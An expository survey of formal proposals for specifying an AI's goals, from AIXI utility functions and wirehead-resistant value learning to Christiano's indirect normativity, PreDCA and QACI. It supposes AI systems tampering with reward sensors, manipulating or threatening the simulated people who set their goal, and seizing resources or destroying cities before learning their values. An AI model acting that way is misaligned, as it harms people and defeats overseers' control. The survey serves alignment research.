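AIXI does not settle on one model, so a utility function for AIXI has to work across all the programs that fit its history. In 2012 two contributors to LessWrong, an online forum, proposed such functions. One was Anja Heinisch, a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), whose *Universal agents and utility functions* replaced AIXI's reward with a utility function of the whole history, much as Dewey had done.

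In December 2012 Alex Mennen put the utility function inside the sum over programs:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) Σ(q) U(q, a₁…aₘ) · 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is the AIXI equation with U in place of the rewards. A deterministic program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens in a hypothetical world, including events the agent never sees, so U can be computed by running the program and inspecting its memory. Suppose a program simulates the robot's room. The camera shows the same image of a clean floor whether the robot sweeps or hangs up the photograph, but the floor in the program's memory is clean only if the robot sweeps. A utility function based only on camera images scores both futures as 1, whereas Mennen's can score sweeping as 1 and hanging up the photograph as 0.

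The two proposals have the same expressive power mathematically. Suppose two programs produce the same history, one with three quarters of the weight and a clean floor, the other with one quarter and a dirty floor. If a clean floor has a utility of 1 and a dirty floor 0, giving that history a utility of 0.75 in Heinisch's version leads to the same choices as scoring the programs separately. But Heinisch's designers would have to calculate that number for every history, using the uncomputable universal prior. Mennen's designers only need to specify the utility of a clean floor in each possible world, and the prior determines how much weight each world gets.

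They also have to keep U within fixed limits. As programs get longer, the quantities they can describe grow much faster than the programs' prior weights shrink. If utility can grow with those quantities, the terms in the expected utility sum need not shrink, and under fairly general assumptions the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

A commenter on Heinisch's post *Universal agents and utility functions* responded "If only the problem was that easy" to the suggestion that one could "just define a utility function" over future histories.

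### Finding the same object in every program

Mennen's function has to identify a floor in every program that could be the world. One program might store a map of rooms and the amount of dirt in each. Another might store the positions of particles, and a third might store a quantum state in which a floor would be hard to identify.

Peter de Blanc had described a version of this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology here is the set of states and objects an agent uses to model the world. Programmers can assign utilities by hand to the states of an ontology they designed, but they may not understand one that the agent has learned. When the agent upgrades its ontology, someone or something has to translate the utility function before the agent can use it again. De Blanc notes that defining utility entirely in terms of percepts avoids the problem,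 because the set of possible percept sequences stays the same. But those are the utility functions that give agents a reason to use the delusion box.

AIXI's hypotheses include every computable ontology, so the translation has to be ready before its first action. Suppose the search routine inside U recognises floors only in room-map programs and returns 0 for all others. After some experiments in physics, particle programs have 99% of the weight. An action's expected utility is then 0.01 times its utility in the room-map programs, plus 0.99 times zero. The agent therefore ranks actions entirely by the room-map programs, even though the experiments have almost refuted them. If the routine instead wrongly identifies some other pattern in the particle programs as a clean floor, the agent will try to produce that pattern.

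*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that everything humans value exists only in high-level models, such as those that contain tables and chairs. A preference for short programs does not help find those models. A program that predicts percepts from particles does not need a variable for floors, and adding one would make the program longer. If the real world is too complex for any program in the mixture, the best predictors are approximations. Programs gain weight only by predicting percepts, so nothing ensures that they approximate the valued objects well.

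Vanessa Kosoy's *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* attempts to construct a utility function, starting with an agent that wants as many gliders as possible in the Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and gliders are small patterns that travel across it. So that the agent need not assume the Game of Life is the whole world, Kosoy fixes a code that translates any infinite bit sequence into a history of the grid, whether or not that history obeys the rules. The new utility function favours histories in which many cells obey the rules and many of those cells contain gliders. An agent with this function would search whatever universe it inhabits for instances of the game and make gliders there. Kosoy suggests that human preferences have a similar form, with an innate model of people and their emotions in place of the grid.

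In the most detailed comment on the post, the commenter objected that this leaves the main difficulty in place. If the game is running as software on a computer, something still has to find it among the physical events in the machine. Solomonoff induction would probably produce models of physics without the higher levels. A speed prior might produce models with several levels, but not necessarily the levels people use. The commenter proposed giving all programs access to a ready-made Game of Life simulator and seeing which of them use it to shorten their code. However, a program could still contain its own simulator, and the commenter admitted that both of the suggested ways to discourage this had serious flaws.

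### Reward as evidence about utility

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, brought back the reward signal, but their agent treats rewards as evidence about an unknown true utility function. Designers can therefore steer the agent by giving it rewards, without writing the utility function themselves.

In their model the agent takes one action a, which leads to a state s. A human or program with the true utility function observes s and issues the "inner reward", which equals the utility of s. The agent sees only the output of its sensor, r, which differs from the inner reward if the agent has tampered with the sensor. The agent has two sets of beliefs. B covers what will happen, with B(s | a) for states and B(r | s) for sensor readings. C(u) is its prior over utility functions. The value of an action is

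V(a) = Σ over s, r and u of B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

where C(u | s, r) is the agent's belief about u after reading r in state s. To form it, the agent discards every utility function that does not assign r to s.

On its own this changes nothing. All the remaining utility functions assign the value r to state s, so the expected utility of s is r and the agent still maximises reward. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess-playing agent that considers two utility functions. Losing is worth −1 under u₁, the true function, which has a probability of 2/3, and 1 under u₂, which has a probability of 1/3. Both assign 0 to a neutral position. The agent can lose on purpose and fix its sensor at 1. That reading rules out u₁, and under u₂ the loss is worth 1.

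Their remedy is to restrict the agent's actions. It may take an action only if, for every state s the action could lead to and every reward r,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

The left side is the probability that the sensor will show r. The right side is the probability that s has utility r, given the agent's beliefs about utility functions. After a loss, C assigns probability 1/3 to a reward of 1. If the agent fixed the sensor at 1, the probability of the sensor showing 1 would be 1 instead of 1/3, so the agent may not do this.

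| Action | Value without the constraint | Permitted? | Value with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a neutral position, honest sensor | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Lose, honest sensor | −1/3 | Yes | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | No | – |

The central theorem states that for permitted actions the value reduces to

V(a) = Σ over s and u of B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The sensor reading r no longer appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by forging it. The proof shows that if the agent averages its later beliefs about u over the readings it expects, it gets back its present beliefs. It can still learn from the reading it actually receives. Everitt and Hutter give the example of looking in a fridge, where deciding to look should not change one's estimate of whether there is milk, but seeing milk should.

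Designers do not have to list the actions that count as wireheading, or read the agent's internal state to see whether it has tampered with its sensors. But the theorem removes only the incentive to tamper, and some tampered sensors pass the test. A sensor fixed at 0 passes in the neutral position, where both utility functions predict 0. If u₁ and u₂ were equally likely, a sensor that swaps 1 and −1 would pass after a loss, and its reading would teach the agent the wrong utility function. Everitt and Hutter also list the swap as permitted in their own example, but the odds there are two to one, so the swapped sensor would show 1 after a loss with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3 and would fail by their definition.

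The method assumes that B and C are consistent, meaning that they agree in every state where the sensor is honest. If they disagree there, the test also rules out honest actions. Everitt and Hutter suggest starting from B and finding a few states in which the sensor is certainly honest. Each such state gives one linear equation for every possible reward, and the designers solve the equations for C. They could instead start from C, but they would then have to specify how each state distorts the reward. Designers who could do that could simply tell the agent to maximise the inner reward. It is an open question whether universal priors over environments and over utility functions would be consistent enough.

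Everitt and Hutter tested the idea on a toy problem with 20 states. Each state combined one of five situations with one of four sensors: honest, inverted, fixed at the worst reward of −3, or fixed at the best reward of 3. There were ten possible utility functions and seven reward levels. The reward-maximising agent always chose a state with the sensor fixed at 3. The constrained agent recovered C from two honest states, and under most settings it could take only actions with an honest sensor. The experiment confirms that the algebra works when its assumptions hold, but it is little evidence about harder cases, because Everitt and Hutter picked the two honest states themselves and the agent could move to any state at will.

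The theorem also covers only a single action followed by a single reward. An agent that acts repeatedly could use its latest C(u) as a fixed goal at each step, but Everitt and Hutter reject this design. Such an agent would expect its later selves to pursue different goals and would try to avoid learning.

Another weakness is that the pool of utility functions may include one that values a state by what the sensor shows. This function agrees with every reward the agent could receive, genuine or forged, so no reward can be evidence against it, and it gives the agent a direct incentive to tamper with the sensor. Everitt and Hutter hope that its prior weight will be small enough not to matter. A prior that favours short programs makes this doubtful, because a function that reads one number from a sensor may be much shorter than one that finds a chessboard in the agent's model of the world.

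### Hypotheses that stop predicting

Some programs in the universal prior print a few percepts and then nothing more. For a sequence x, the semimeasure loss is the probability that a hypothesis ν gives to x minus the total it gives to all one-step continuations of x:

L(x) = ν(x) − Σ over a of ν(xa)

An agent with a general utility function has to assign a utility to a history that ends because the program generating it stops producing output. It cannot just exclude such programs, because no algorithm can identify them all.

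Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare two interpretations of the missing probability. The usual one treats it as the probability that the agent dies, so designers must assign utilities to finite histories. The other treats it as ignorance. The hypothesis has stopped making predictions, but the world may continue in any way. The agent then considers every way of distributing the missing probability over the possible continuations and uses the one that gives the lowest expected utility. This calculation is called a Choquet integral.

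Their "perilous" environment shows how the usual interpretation works. In each cycle the agent chooses action 1 or 2 and receives a reward equal to the number it chose. Each time it chooses 2, the interaction has a 50% chance of ending before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle t has weight 2^(−t). The safe policy always chooses 1 and is worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. The risky policy always chooses 2 and reaches its t-th reward with probability 2^(−t), so it is worth 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3. An agent that treats the end of the interaction as death therefore chooses the safe policy.

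Under the ignorance interpretation, the ranking can reverse. If the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation after a break gives 1 in every cycle. The risky policy then gets at least 1 per cycle, worth 1 in total, plus an extra 1 in each cycle it reaches, worth ¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. Its value is therefore 4/3, though Wyeth and Hutter note only that it exceeds 2/3 and do not calculate it. If the set of possible rewards also contains 0, the worst continuation gives 0 in every cycle and the value falls back to 2/3, even if the environment never gives a reward of 0. A third option is to rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one, but the agent then ignores the danger.

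| Treatment of the missing probability | Safe policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, possible rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignorance, possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Rescaling | 1 | 2 |

An agent that accepts or refuses a 50% risk of termination because of a reward that never occurs is odd. But the death interpretation has a similar weakness, because the agent's preference depends on where the designers put zero. If they subtract 3 from every reward, the safe policy is worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent now prefers the policy that soon ends the interaction. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on suicidal behaviour in agents whose rewards are all negative. Under the ignorance interpretation, subtracting 3 from every possible reward lowers both values by 3 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

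Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. They also concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. But the ignorance interpretation has a computational advantage. If an algorithm can approximate the utility function and the environment's probabilities from below, it can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. This is not true in general when the loss means death.

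They also prove that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function. Continuity means, roughly, that events far enough in the future make little difference to the total. Without it, there may be no best policy. For example, if first pressing a button in cycle t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t, pressing it one cycle later always gives slightly more, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

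These theorems extend AIXI to a very wide class of goals, but designers still have to choose the goal. The utility function scores sequences of actions and percepts, as Dewey's did, so it can still give the highest score to a robot that hangs a photograph in front of its camera.

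## From 2011: defining human values by the simplest model of a human

An agent that learns values from people can influence what it learns. Armstrong points out that if it asks questions, it can choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or use leading questions. In 2011 and 2012 the researcher Paul Christiano explored a way to collect all the evidence before the agent starts. Designers would record one person's brain and behaviour and define the person as the simplest program that reproduces the recordings. The AI's goal would be whatever that program outputs after a very long period of reflection. The preference for short programs, which AIXI uses to forecast the world, thus becomes part of the goal's definition.

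### A person, a computer and a number

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) takes the term in its title from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Indirect normativity means specifying a process for working out what is good, instead of writing down the answer. Christiano presented his design as the first precise goal, to his knowledge, that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

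The definition combines a person H, a computer T and a number U. H is a mathematical description of one human brain, treated as a function from what the person perceives to what the person does. In simplified form,

H = arg min over p of ℓ(p), subject to p(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every recorded input xᵢ and response yᵢ

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p. Designers do not have to find this program, because the recordings and the formula already determine which one it is.

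With enough data, a program is unlikely to fit by luck. Suppose the brain takes L bits to describe and the recordings contain L + 100 bits of responses. If an unrelated program has an even chance of getting each bit right, it matches them all with probability 2^(−L−100). There are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of L bits or less, so the expected number of lucky matches among them is below 2^(−99).

A LessWrong post, *human minds are fragile*, objects that slight brain damage or a small dose of LSD can transform a person's moral judgement, so a slightly wrong model of a person might have very different values. Christiano replied in the comments that this sensitivity makes a person easier to specify, because wrong models soon make wrong predictions and observation rules them out. The reply works for errors that affect the recorded behaviour, but the recordings would not rule out a model that matches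 every laboratory session and goes wrong only after a century of reflection.

T is an idealised computer with unlimited speed and memory, which the person operates through a terminal. It can be formally described in a short form, for example as a version of the programming language Python without memory limits. Christiano expected the person to start by creating pleasant surroundings and some company, which could be copies of the person, emulations of other people, or people found by simulating worlds like Earth. This community could then study ethics for as long as it needed and design wiser successors.

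U is the number, say between 0 and 1, that the process finally outputs. The AI chooses the actions with the highest expected U.

The process takes no input from the AI, but U can still depend on what the AI does, because the people in T have enough computing power to simulate the AI and its surroundings. They can pick the number based on what the simulated AI does, perhaps 0.9 if it protects the Earth's population and 0.1 if it does not. The simulated AI runs the same program as the real one, so both make the same choice. Under some decision theories, such as updateless decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every copy of its own calculation. Such an agent would protect the population to raise U, even though nobody ever runs H or T.

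### Acting on a number that nobody can compute

A 2023 blog post, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but infeasible to count. We can still settle many bets about that number, because by the prime number theorem roughly one in every 9 × 10²⁹ integers in that range is prime.

An AI could form similar estimates of U. Suppose it is deciding whether to leave a city alone or replace it with computers. It thinks there is a 95% chance that the people in T would assign 0.8 to leaving the city alone and 0 to replacing it, and a 5% chance that they would assign 0.5 and 0.9. Leaving the city alone then has an expected U of 0.785 and replacing it has an expected U of 0.045, so the AI can choose between them without simulating any of H's thoughts.

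The example depends on the AI arriving at the figure of 95%. Christiano argued that if the AI can do any reasoning that humans can, it will avoid whatever humans suspect U would score badly, such as torture.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, answered with a thought experiment in which the designers don't give the AI the brain recordings, only a cryptographic hash of them. This is a short string computed from the recordings, from which nobody can feasibly recover them. The definition of H now starts with a brute-force search for the recordings that match the hash. If the hash is long enough to rule out collisions, H and U are unchanged. People who know where the hash came from can still say that U probably rates torture as bad, but the AI cannot work this out from the formal definition alone unless it can break the hash.

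Christiano replied that the AI could notice how well people predict one another and borrow their models, or ask them. Dai doubted both. The AI would need a usable model of a human before it could borrow that human's model of other people, and Dai thought it might begin with too little computing power to extract one even from unhashed recordings. He also found it unclear what the AI could ask, since the people answering would not know how to express "torture" in the AI's formal terms.

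The thought experiment shows that a definition can be correct and still give an agent no guidance. Christiano later called this a basic concern with the 2012 definition. Part of this concern is now less pressing because language models learn a great deal about human moral judgement from text. But an AI would still have to infer that a formula about brain recordings refers to one of the people it knows how to predict.

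### What else the shortest program could be

Four months before publishing the full proposal, Christiano (2011) described in *Hazards for formal specifications* several ways a definition based on short programs could pick out something other than the intended person. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour may be the laws of physics plus directions for finding the person.

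By a rough calculation, a program that simulates the universe and locates the person in it could be far shorter than a direct description of the person's brain. The observable universe contains about 10¹⁸⁵ Planck volumes, the smallest volumes usually considered in physics, and has lasted about 10⁶¹ Planck times. Picking out one place and one moment therefore takes about 820 bits. The program also needs the laws, the starting conditions and a rule for reading behaviour off the particles, which might add thousands of bits. The brain has on the order of 10¹⁴ synapses, so describing it directly would take about 10¹⁴ bits even at one bit per synapse. If the universe involves real chance, the program must also encode the chance events that produced this particular person, and it may lose much of its advantage.

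Such a program would reproduce the recordings perfectly, but it would describe only what the person did in actual history. The proposal requires a prediction of what the person would do at a terminal with unlimited computing power, and no such terminal appears in that history. The program could return anything for inputs outside the recordings and still fit the data.

Penalising programs for running time as well as length would help here, because simulating a universe takes vastly more steps than simulating one brain. But the list also includes hazards from other agents. An agent with far greater resources could simulate the recording experiment and predict what the subject will say. If it could also alter the subject's surroundings, it could control the results without the subject noticing. For example, it could choose the news the subject reads before each session, so that the simplest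 program that fits the recordings reproduces the opinions the agent wanted.

The subject can cause a similar problem. A subject who knows that the recordings will define an AI's goal has a reason to give answers that lead to the goal they want, and these may differ from how they would otherwise behave. Christiano later extended this concern, in his work on the universal prior, to simulators with their own motives. Changing the measure of complexity might remove individual hazards, but no change appeared to remove them all.

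### Objections to the reflection

Even a perfect H might reach bad conclusions. One LessWrong commenter imagined a person locked in a box for life to answer an obvious moral question. The person might grow resentful, become mentally ill after the first ten years, and answer wrongly out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power could make the box very comfortable. The commenter then pointed out that this gives the person every opportunity to procrastinate or wirehead. The person's first decisions also shape all later ones, and the person must, alone, keep their own values from drifting while learning to build a stable society of emulated minds.

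The person could also type a program that never stops, leaving U without a value. Christiano suggested a time limit, perhaps a million years, for ordinary commands. But the person eventually needs to run computations of any length, so no fixed limit would work for every command.

Setting up the model also involves moral choices. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* asks which person to model, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long. It also asks whether the model should get hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, which is a reason to leave it out, but the capacity to suffer may be part of what makes people care about others. These technical decisions will affect the AI's final goal unless very different starting points lead to the same conclusions. Christiano hoped that reflection could continue long enough for the conclusions to stop changing, but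 they could stop changing without being right.

**Influence from the AI.** The AI tries to maximise U, and the people in T decide the value of U. If they simulate the AI while deliberating, its choices can affect theirs. For instance, it could adopt a policy of rewarding or threatening them so that they define U in a way that is easy to maximise. One participant in the discussion thought this was a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

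Another replied that the AI cannot influence people who do not listen to it, so they should deliberate without simulating it and then output their result blindly. This protects the deliberation but removes the link between U and the AI's behaviour in Christiano's version. He wanted the people in T to be able to watch the AI reason about them and set the number in response, so that they could, for example, encourage it to replace itself with a better design. A compromise is to finish the moral deliberation first and simulate the AI only when scoring its behaviour. The people would then have to recognise when to switch, and to build a simulation that cannot manipulate them.

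A related worry is that a distant agent, which the AI can only reason about, could blackmail it. In the LessWrong discussion *an argument against indirect normativity*, one commenter accepts that blackmail could give such an agent control of an AI whose designers had not planned for it. But the commenter adds that any AI with a similar decision theory has this problem, whether or not its goal is indirect.

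**Selfish values.** If people care largely about their own lives, the people in T would eventually realise this and might then set U to reward the AI for benefiting them instead of the biological humans outside. A faithful emulation of someone who prefers their own survival to a stranger's would apply that preference to itself rather than to the original person. Christiano also acknowledged that people who discovered they were hypothetical would probably change their views about how much hypothetical people matter.

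An AI that at first understands U poorly can still see that energy and computers would help with almost any goal. Several participants worried that it would seize them, harming the world, and learn only afterwards that doing so had lowered U. If the AI considers it equally likely that destroying a city would raise or lower U by the same amount, those possibilities cancel out, and even a small gain in computing power is enough reason to destroy the city.

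The main reply was that such an AI also has a reason to keep its options open, since it can use a city later but may be unable to rebuild one. This reason applies only to things the AI cannot restore. Max Harms, who writes as Raelifin, warns that an AI aiming to want what its principal wants might wipe out humanity as long as it saved the principal's brain state, since it could then work out the principal's values later. Recordings made in advance increase this risk because they let the AI learn what U is without a living person.

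### Why simplicity cannot separate preferences from mistakes

Christiano's H reproduces a person's errors along with everything else, and T gives the person time to correct them. Inverse reinforcement learning is a more direct attempt to infer a person's preferences from their behaviour, by finding the reward function that their actions appear to maximise. Since people make mistakes, the method also needs a model of how they choose.

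In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that a preference for simplicity does not solve this problem. They describe a person by a policy π, which gives the person's action in every situation. An explanation of the policy is a pair (P, R), where R is a reward function and P is a "planner", a rule that turns reward functions into policies. The pair fits the policy if P(R) = π. The planner contains all the person's biases and errors.

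For example, a customer in a café can order cake or salad. The customer orders cake when it is on display and salad when it is in the kitchen. At least five explanations fit this behaviour perfectly:

| Planner | Reward | What an AI maximising that reward would serve |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the option with the highest reward | 1 for whatever the customer orders, 0 for the other dish | Cake if it is on display, otherwise salad |
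| Choose the option with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever the customer orders, 0 for the other dish | Salad if cake is on display, otherwise cake |
| Order cake if it is on display and salad otherwise, ignoring the reward | 0 for both dishes | Either |
| Choose the highest reward, but give in to cake on display | 1 for salad, 0 for cake | Always salad |
| Choose the highest reward, but forget cake that is out of sight | 1 for cake, 0 for salad | Always cake |

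The top three explanations are degenerate: they make the customer perfectly rational, perfectly anti-rational or entirely indifferent, and they exist for every possible policy. The other two are the kind a friend might offer, and they lead to opposite meal recommendations. All five match the same behavior in every situation, so watching more orders can't show which is right. If the customer behaves differently in a new situation than the policy predicts, one can adjust the policy and construct all three degenerate explanations again.

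Simplicity does not rule out the degenerate explanations either. If a pair (P, R) fits the policy π, applying P to R generates π, so the pair can be at most a constant number of bits shorter than the shortest program for π. Each degenerate pair consists of that shortest program plus a few fixed instructions, such as "reward whatever π does" and "choose the highest reward". So for every policy, however complicated, the degenerate pairs are within a constant number of bits of the simplest pair that fits.

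The explanation a human would find reasonable is likely to be longer, because it contains information that the policy lacks about which actions express a preference and which are mistakes. If this information took 1,000 extra bits, the reasonable explanation would start with a weight 2^1000 times smaller, and no observation of behaviour could offset that.

An AI that picks the wrong pair can produce nearly the worst possible outcome according to the person's real preferences. The anti-rational explanation reverses the sign of the rational one's reward function, so an AI that adopted it would work against everything the person tries to do.

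The theorem rules out learning preferences from behaviour and simplicity alone. It leaves open methods that add assumptions, for instance that people usually mean what they say when calm, or that regret is a sign of a mistake. Brain recordings provide more evidence, but someone still has to decide which brain processes count as preferences.

Christiano's proposal largely avoids the theorem, because H only has to predict what the person does. But it adds the assumption that what matters is whatever the person endorses after reflecting in T. The customer in the café could think about the order for a thousand years and then report a preference, so nobody would need to interpret the order. Whether that report should define the person's values is a moral judgement the designers make when they choose the set-up.

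### Reading utility functions from people and brains

Vanessa Kosoy, whose utility function for gliders appeared in the previous section, thought that exactly predicting the result of a very long deliberation might be infeasible, and that it was hard to define which approximate predictions are acceptable. But Kosoy expected that human values could be defined rigorously, just as Solomonoff induction made the vague idea of learning from observation precise.

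In 2022 Kosoy proposed PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance. The AI looks for agents whose actions brought it into existence, picks out its users among them, infers their utility functions and helps them. A candidate utility function u gets a weight proportional to

2^(−K(u)) / q(u)

where K(u) is the length of its shortest description and q(u) is the probability that a randomly chosen policy would do at least as well by u as the user does. A utility function therefore gets a high weight if it is simple and the user is unusually good at maximising it.

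This formula assumes that users are fairly competent, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem requires. It deals with two of the degenerate explanations. If the user is indifferent between all outcomes, every policy does equally well, so q(u) is 1. It is also 1 if the user always chooses the worst option, since no random policy can do worse.

A utility function that rewards whatever the user does is harder to exclude. Suppose a user makes 100 choices between two options, and a utility function with a 20-bit description agrees with 90 of them. A policy that flips coins would do as well with a probability of about 2^(−56), so this function gets a weight of about 2^36. A rival function that agrees with all 100 choices has a q of 2^(−100), but its description must also specify the ten exceptions. If they follow no pattern, listing them takes about 44 bits, and the rival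 also gets a weight of about 2^36. If they follow a pattern that takes only 15 bits to describe, such as "cake is on display", the rival's weight is 2^65, about 500 million times greater. In this example the formula doesn't clearly identify random mistakes as mistakes, and it treats systematic ones as preferences.

Kosoy renamed the design "physicalist superimitation" in 2023. It remains a mathematical proposal, built on Kosoy's theory of how an agent can reason about a physical world that contains it.

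June Ku's MetaEthical.AI starts from brains instead of behaviour. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the design assumes access to mathematical models of the world and of all adult human brains, as networks of cause and effect. It assigns each brain a rational utility function and combines these functions using a social welfare function, a rule for weighing different people's interests. Because it models the causes of behaviour, it can in principle distinguish two customers who order the same meals for different reasons. To do so, it relies on a philosophical theory of what makes a brain state a preference or a moral norm.

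In the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a commenter preferred Christiano's 2012 design because it takes fewer positions on the nature of ethics. The commenter also doubted that people's fundamental norms determine their moral views, which seem to depend heavily on the competition for status around them. Some people may want to prevent further reflection from changing their present views, and a faithful model of their norms could lead the AI to prevent it. Ku's proposal specifies a goal in considerable detail, but it starts from brain models that nobody has.

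### Counterfactual questions in place of a simulated brain

Tamsin Leake, of the research group Orthogonal, found it hard to predict whether PreDCA's mathematics would pick out a part of the user's mind with a desirable utility function. In 2022 Leake proposed the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), which returns to Christiano's idea of asking a person. It replaces the brain recordings with an ordinary real-world event. A user receives a large data file (the question), works for a fixed period, perhaps a day, and then saves another file (the answer). The AI's goal refers to the answer the user would have saved if given a different question.

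One day is too short to settle the nature of human values, but the user can pass the work on by writing an answer that contains notes and a new question. These become the input to another counterfactual copy of the same day. A thousand such steps give almost three years of work, and the chain can be as long as the user likes. Each copy of the user starts with only the file, so no one has to spend a century alone. But if one copy writes down a mistake or a misleading instruction, every later copy starts from it.

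The mathematical definition has to find the two files within a hypothetical world, which is described as a program and its states. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* does this with a "carver", which splits a world into a piece of data and everything else. The carver also provides one function that extracts the corresponding data from other worlds and another that replaces it with different data. In most worlds the result would be garbage. The hope is that the carvings that work give a consistent signal that stands out from the noise of those that fail.

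Large random files make the search easier. One gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so the chance of finding the same file at any given place by accident is 2^(−8,000,000,000). But the file will have several real copies, for example on a disk, in a computer's memory and in a network cable. If the definition replaces a backup that the user never opens, the answer does not change and the chain of reflection never starts. A carver could also "find" the file where it does not exist if its extraction rule includes the file's contents. Penalising complicated rules makes this less likely, so QACI also depends on simplicity, but uses it to locate a file instead of a mind.

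Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* presents a version that they believe has most of the critical details filled in. Orthogonal's index of its work, *the qaci alignment plan table of contents*, has one group of posts on locating the files and another on how an AI with such a goal would run over time. The plan still requires an AI that can take a mathematical expression as its goal and reason well about the expression's value. Dai's hash argument therefore also applies to QACI, although a day at a computer is probably easier to reason about than a century in T.

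### From the person in a box to people in the world

Christiano moved away from the simplest-model part of the proposal. In his comment on *human minds are fragile*, he wrote that other approaches had mostly superseded it and that the box had never really been necessary. He thought the other half of the proposal, learning what people would want by asking what they would decide in a favourable environment, was more important. His *Indirect decision theory* considers having an AI maximise the expected value of a judgement about each action, U′(a), instead of the utility of the resulting world, U(w). The AI could then leave even open questions in decision theory to the process that makes the judgement. He was unsure whether this was a satisfactory replacement.

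In 2021 he returned to indirect normativity as part of a research programme on getting AI systems to report what they know. In this version, the people who define utility live in the real world, and their AI defends them while they deliberate. Each person says what they want the future to look like, and can pass the decision to a slightly wiser future self or to someone else. So the AI has to answer questions about ordinary people in futures it might bring about, instead of about an emulation with an infinite computer.

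Even with this change, a chain of delegation may lead to a person in a future that the AI considers very unlikely, and the AI may have had no reason to learn to predict such people. A person may also realise that the AI made a bad mistake early on, but keep quiet because undoing it would prevent them from ever existing. Christiano acknowledged that it was not clear how to handle this problem, which is a version of the selfishness objection from 2012 applied to people outside a simulation.

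All these designs eventually give the AI a result to optimise. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) rejects this approach, and also rejects unconditional obedience to any particular person or group. It proposes a constitution for the AI that would preserve the people, institutions and spare resources needed for moral philosophy to continue, and guarantee a minimum level of welfare to existing beings whose interests count morally. This way, a mistake about ethics need not become permanent. But the AI would still have to recognise people, institutions and welfare in its own model of the world, and a formal version of the constitution would have to define them.

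## From 2013: the choice of programming language and the agent's place in its world

Christiano's definition of a person and AIXI's forecasts of reward both depend on the lengths of programs. Those lengths depend on the reference machine (in effect, the programming language), which Solomonoff's theory does not specify. The choice of machine matters little for prediction in the long run, because changing it changes the total number of errors by at most a constant. AIXI's actions have no such guarantee, and by 2013 Orseau had shown that in some computable environments AIXI never learns to act optimally. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how badly AIXI can act with the wrong reference machine.

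### Two bad reference machines

One of their machines makes AIXI indifferent between all its actions. Suppose the agent has two possible actions, 0 and 1, and a lifetime of m steps. The machine uses the first m bits of every program as a scrambling key. It flips the agent's action wherever the key contains a 1, then runs the rest of the program on the scrambled actions. If m is 3, there are eight keys of equal weight. Whatever three actions the agent takes, the keys turn them into each of the eight possible sequences exactly once. AIXI therefore forecasts the same rewards for every policy.

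This "indifference prior" is rather artificial. The machine has no programs of m bits or fewer, and for an agent that lives longer than m steps, the later actions matter again.

The "dogmatic prior" has no such time limit. Choose any computable policy π, such as "do nothing", and let ξ be an ordinary universal prior over environments. Leike and Hutter construct an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. The new prior is

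ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. It gives every computable environment some weight, so it is a universal prior like any other. With this prior, AIXI follows π as long as the average reward it expects from doing so is above ε, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose ε is 0.1, and π keeps a cleaning robot in its charging dock. The supervisor gives a reward of 0.2 for each evening in the dock and would give 1 for each evening of cleaning. The prior weight of ν is ten times that of ξ.

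| Action | Average reward under ν (weight 10/11) | Average reward under ξ (weight 1/11) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dock | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Clean the floor | 0 | 1 | 0.09 |

The robot stays in the dock, although cleaning would earn it five times as much. Both ν and ξ predict the reward of 0.2 it gets each evening, so the odds between them are still ten to one after a thousand evenings. Showing the robot a film of another robot earning 1 for cleaning would not help, because as long as the robot obeys π, ν makes the same predictions as ξ, including about films. A single evening of cleaning would refute ν, but the robot expects to lose all its future rewards if it cleans.

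A supervisor who understood the problem could lower the reward for staying in the dock. Once the robot expects less than about 0.09 per evening there, it will try cleaning because it has so little to lose. If ε were 0.001, its expected reward would have to fall below about 0.001 before it tried.

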